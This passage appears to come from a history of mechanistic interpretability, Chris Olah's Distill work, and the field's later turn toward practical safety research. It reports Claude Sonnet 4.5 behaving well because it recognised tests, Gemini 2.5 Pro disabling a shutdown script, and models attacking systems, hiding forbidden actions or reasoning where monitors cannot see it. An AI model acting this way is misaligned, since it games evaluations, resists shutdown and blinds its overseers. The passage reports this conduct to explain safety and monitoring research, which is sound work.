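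Olah described several of these ideas in 2021, in the first of his two interviews with 80,000 Hours. His most ambitious hope was that people would understand everything inside a powerful AI system and could be confident that it wasn't lying to them. If that proved impossible, they might still understand one part well enough to tell whether the system was being manipulative at that moment. If that also failed, they might catch some problems some of the time.

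Inspections that catch only some dangerous flaws would still be useful. If one system in ten had such a flaw, and developers found and fixed 30 percent of them, the share of systems released with a flaw would fall from 10 percent to 7 percent. The inspections would also help people estimate the risk. If they found flaws in 3 systems out of 100, researchers who knew the detection rate could infer that about 10 had been flawed. Olah made this point without numbers, saying that partial success could show society how common safety problems were as systems became more powerful.

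He acknowledged that this was far from happening. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, millions of times more than the largest circuit his group had carefully understood, which had about 50,000. He also said he had no "very confident take on safety", because he had often been wrong and thought that theorizing in advance could easily lead people astray. He preferred to study real systems and see how they might be unsafe.

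This attitude probably helped Olah with other researchers, since he was asking them to look at evidence, not to accept a theory about the future. Hubinger (2020) summarized Olah's wider hope as a machine learning field that resembled the natural sciences and sought understanding first. People could support that goal for the science alone.

Olah has recalled, though, that colleagues at Google Brain were confused when he brought up effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in the risks of AI. They were already working with him by then, so their confusion suggests that he had earned his place there without their sharing, or even recognizing, the ideas behind some of his work.

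### What surveys can add

Gates and Burns (2022) came closest to testing which presentation of the safety argument works best. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to read several introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

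The researchers tended to prefer technical texts by machine learning researchers to more philosophical ones. Their favorite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Joe Carlsmith's long philosophical report on AI systems that seek power and Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard ranked near the bottom.

The study was a small pilot, and the texts differed in length, author and argument, so it can't show that technical content caused the difference in ratings. Gates had also written one of the better-rated texts. None of the texts came from Distill, and researchers can rate an essay highly without changing their research because of it.

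Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 78 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. This idea is central to the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. So at least 57 percent of the experts thought researchers should be concerned but had not heard the term, though some may have known the idea itself.

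Neither survey shows whether Distill changed anyone's mind, but they make it plausible that a technical article by respected researchers would put off fewer people than a philosophical argument about power-seeking AI. They also suggest that researchers can develop a general concern about safety without learning the reasoning that first motivated people like Olah. Events after 2021, such as the rapid improvement of chatbots, may have spread that concern far more than any article about curve detectors.

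### Complaints from academic interpretability

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had a different objection. Many of them already believed people should look inside neural networks, but they complained that the newcomers ignored earlier work.

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) traced the dispute through the term "mechanistic interpretability". Olah coined it for the *Circuits* work, to distinguish it from saliency maps, which were losing credibility. The term first had a technical meaning, the study of the causes inside a network that produce its output. People later broadened it to cover any study of a network's internals, then used it for work by one community, and finally for interpretability in general.

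The approach was new to image research, where most interpretability researchers worked on saliency. Machine learning as a whole also paid more attention to images than to language. When Saphra examined the papers at ICML in 2020, over three times as many mentioned the leading computer vision conference as mentioned any of the main NLP conferences. While studying InceptionV1, Olah and his colleagues had little reason to know what language researchers were doing.

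This changed in 2021, when the group, by then at Anthropic, moved from images to language models. NLP researchers had been analyzing such models since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular at their conferences. They had studied individual neurons, switched off parts of models to see what changed, and argued at length about which methods could be trusted.

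One of those methods was probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict something from a model's activations for many words, such as whether each word is a noun. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the model represents nouns, because the classifier might have learned the distinction by itself. Some researchers found that their probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, so the field developed stricter comparisons. A newcomer who hadn't read this work could easily repeat the mistake of treating a classifier's success as proof.

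Some complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected were sarcastic. Jacob Andreas of MIT wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that a 2023 paper on controlling language models had failed to engage with about five years of earlier research, though in the same message he called the paper important and said he was excited to see it.

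A guide by Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, shows how hard it was to decide which work counted as mechanistic. Nanda included activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter. He credited the technique to a 2022 paper but didn't count the paper itself, which used the technique to edit a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

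The safety motive made this separation worse. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed language models might threaten humanity. They shared their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems. NLP researchers often didn't know about these discussions, and the newcomers may have taken the researchers' absence as a lack of interest.

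The safety community did much to help people enter the field without the usual training. Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) has brought in many researchers from outside machine learning, and charities connected to effective altruism have given millions of dollars to interpretability research. Olah needed a Thiel Fellowship and a few generous mentors, but a newcomer in 2024 could apply to a program that existed largely because other people shared his concern about safety.

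The money and enthusiasm also attracted the academics. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that NLP researchers increasingly call their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders look for the word. The label is therefore weak evidence that a researcher accepts the argument that advanced AI is dangerous.

Belinkov invited the newcomers to submit papers to NLP conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on the dispute in 2023. Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers still largely avoided the specialized NLP conferences, though they had begun to publish at general machine learning ones. The main NLP association's rules about posting papers before review had discouraged them, but the association has since relaxed those rules.

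Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and a handful of social media posts can't show how many of their colleagues were annoyed. But they credit the newcomers with making the whole field popular, and they thank both Olah and Nanda for discussing the paper with them. Hardly any of the complaints they collected are about researchers' lack of degrees. Most are about missing citations and repeated work, and they mostly concern language model research that came out after the main Distill articles.

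### Safety begins to set the agenda

People who shared Olah's safety motive could also turn against his methods, because they needed explanations of networks to help prevent a disaster, not just satisfy curiosity. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that some in the safety community doubted the value of mechanistic interpretability, and warned that money and researchers might leave the field if those doubts spread.

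By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda no longer hoped that researchers would fully reverse engineer AI models. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had given up this goal in favor of work that would more directly help artificial general intelligence "go well". They were willing to stop calling their work mechanistic interpretability.

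Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing a model called Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for bad behavior and found none at all. The model had become better at recognizing when it was in a test, and was behaving well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it:

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*,

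where *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the direction and *α* sets how much of it to remove. With its awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of the tests. The researchers had repaired a safety test without understanding most of what the model was doing.

The DeepMind team contrasted this with its own work on sparse autoencoders, the tool that many researchers had adopted to deal with superposition. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, mainly by measuring how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. Nanda and colleagues came to think this measure was not very informative. For example, they had expected the method to produce classifiers that performed better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They now advise researchers to choose an objective task that stands in for the real goal, and to try simple methods first.

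In one case, researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read its written reasoning and traced the behavior to two conflicting instructions, one to finish some math problems and one to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

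Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether this was progress. One argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could never have planned their work around its later uses. Others replied that most progress comes from small practical improvements. Nanda and colleagues accepted that some of the field should keep doing basic science, but thought too many researchers were drawn to it because they enjoyed it.

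Another commenter had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a well-known list of research problems, because he doubted it would work. He blamed the long dominance of Olah's approach on "genius worship", and described Olah as a close friend of the community's inner circle. The charge is serious because it would mean that some of Olah's standing among safety researchers came from friendship and admiration instead of results. Cammarata's admission that one misread circuit convinced much of the field gives the charge some support. But the commenter had opposed the approach for years and offered no evidence about why other people had followed it. DeepMind's team followed it for a while, tested it on practical problems and then changed course, which suggests that the team wasn't acting out of worship.

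Anthropic's interpretability team, which had continued the *Circuits* work, made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now prioritizes research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

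Lindsey's reasons are about present-day systems. Some AI models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. In 2016, by contrast, Amodei and colleagues had to invent a cleaning robot to make accidents seem concrete. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

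One of the newer tools turns activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

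Like Distill's pictures, these descriptions are easy to take in, and they carry a similar risk. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

Even researchers who study single neurons now have to show practical results, whereas the Distill articles could present the subject as a scientific question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons in language models are useful for safety work. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples.
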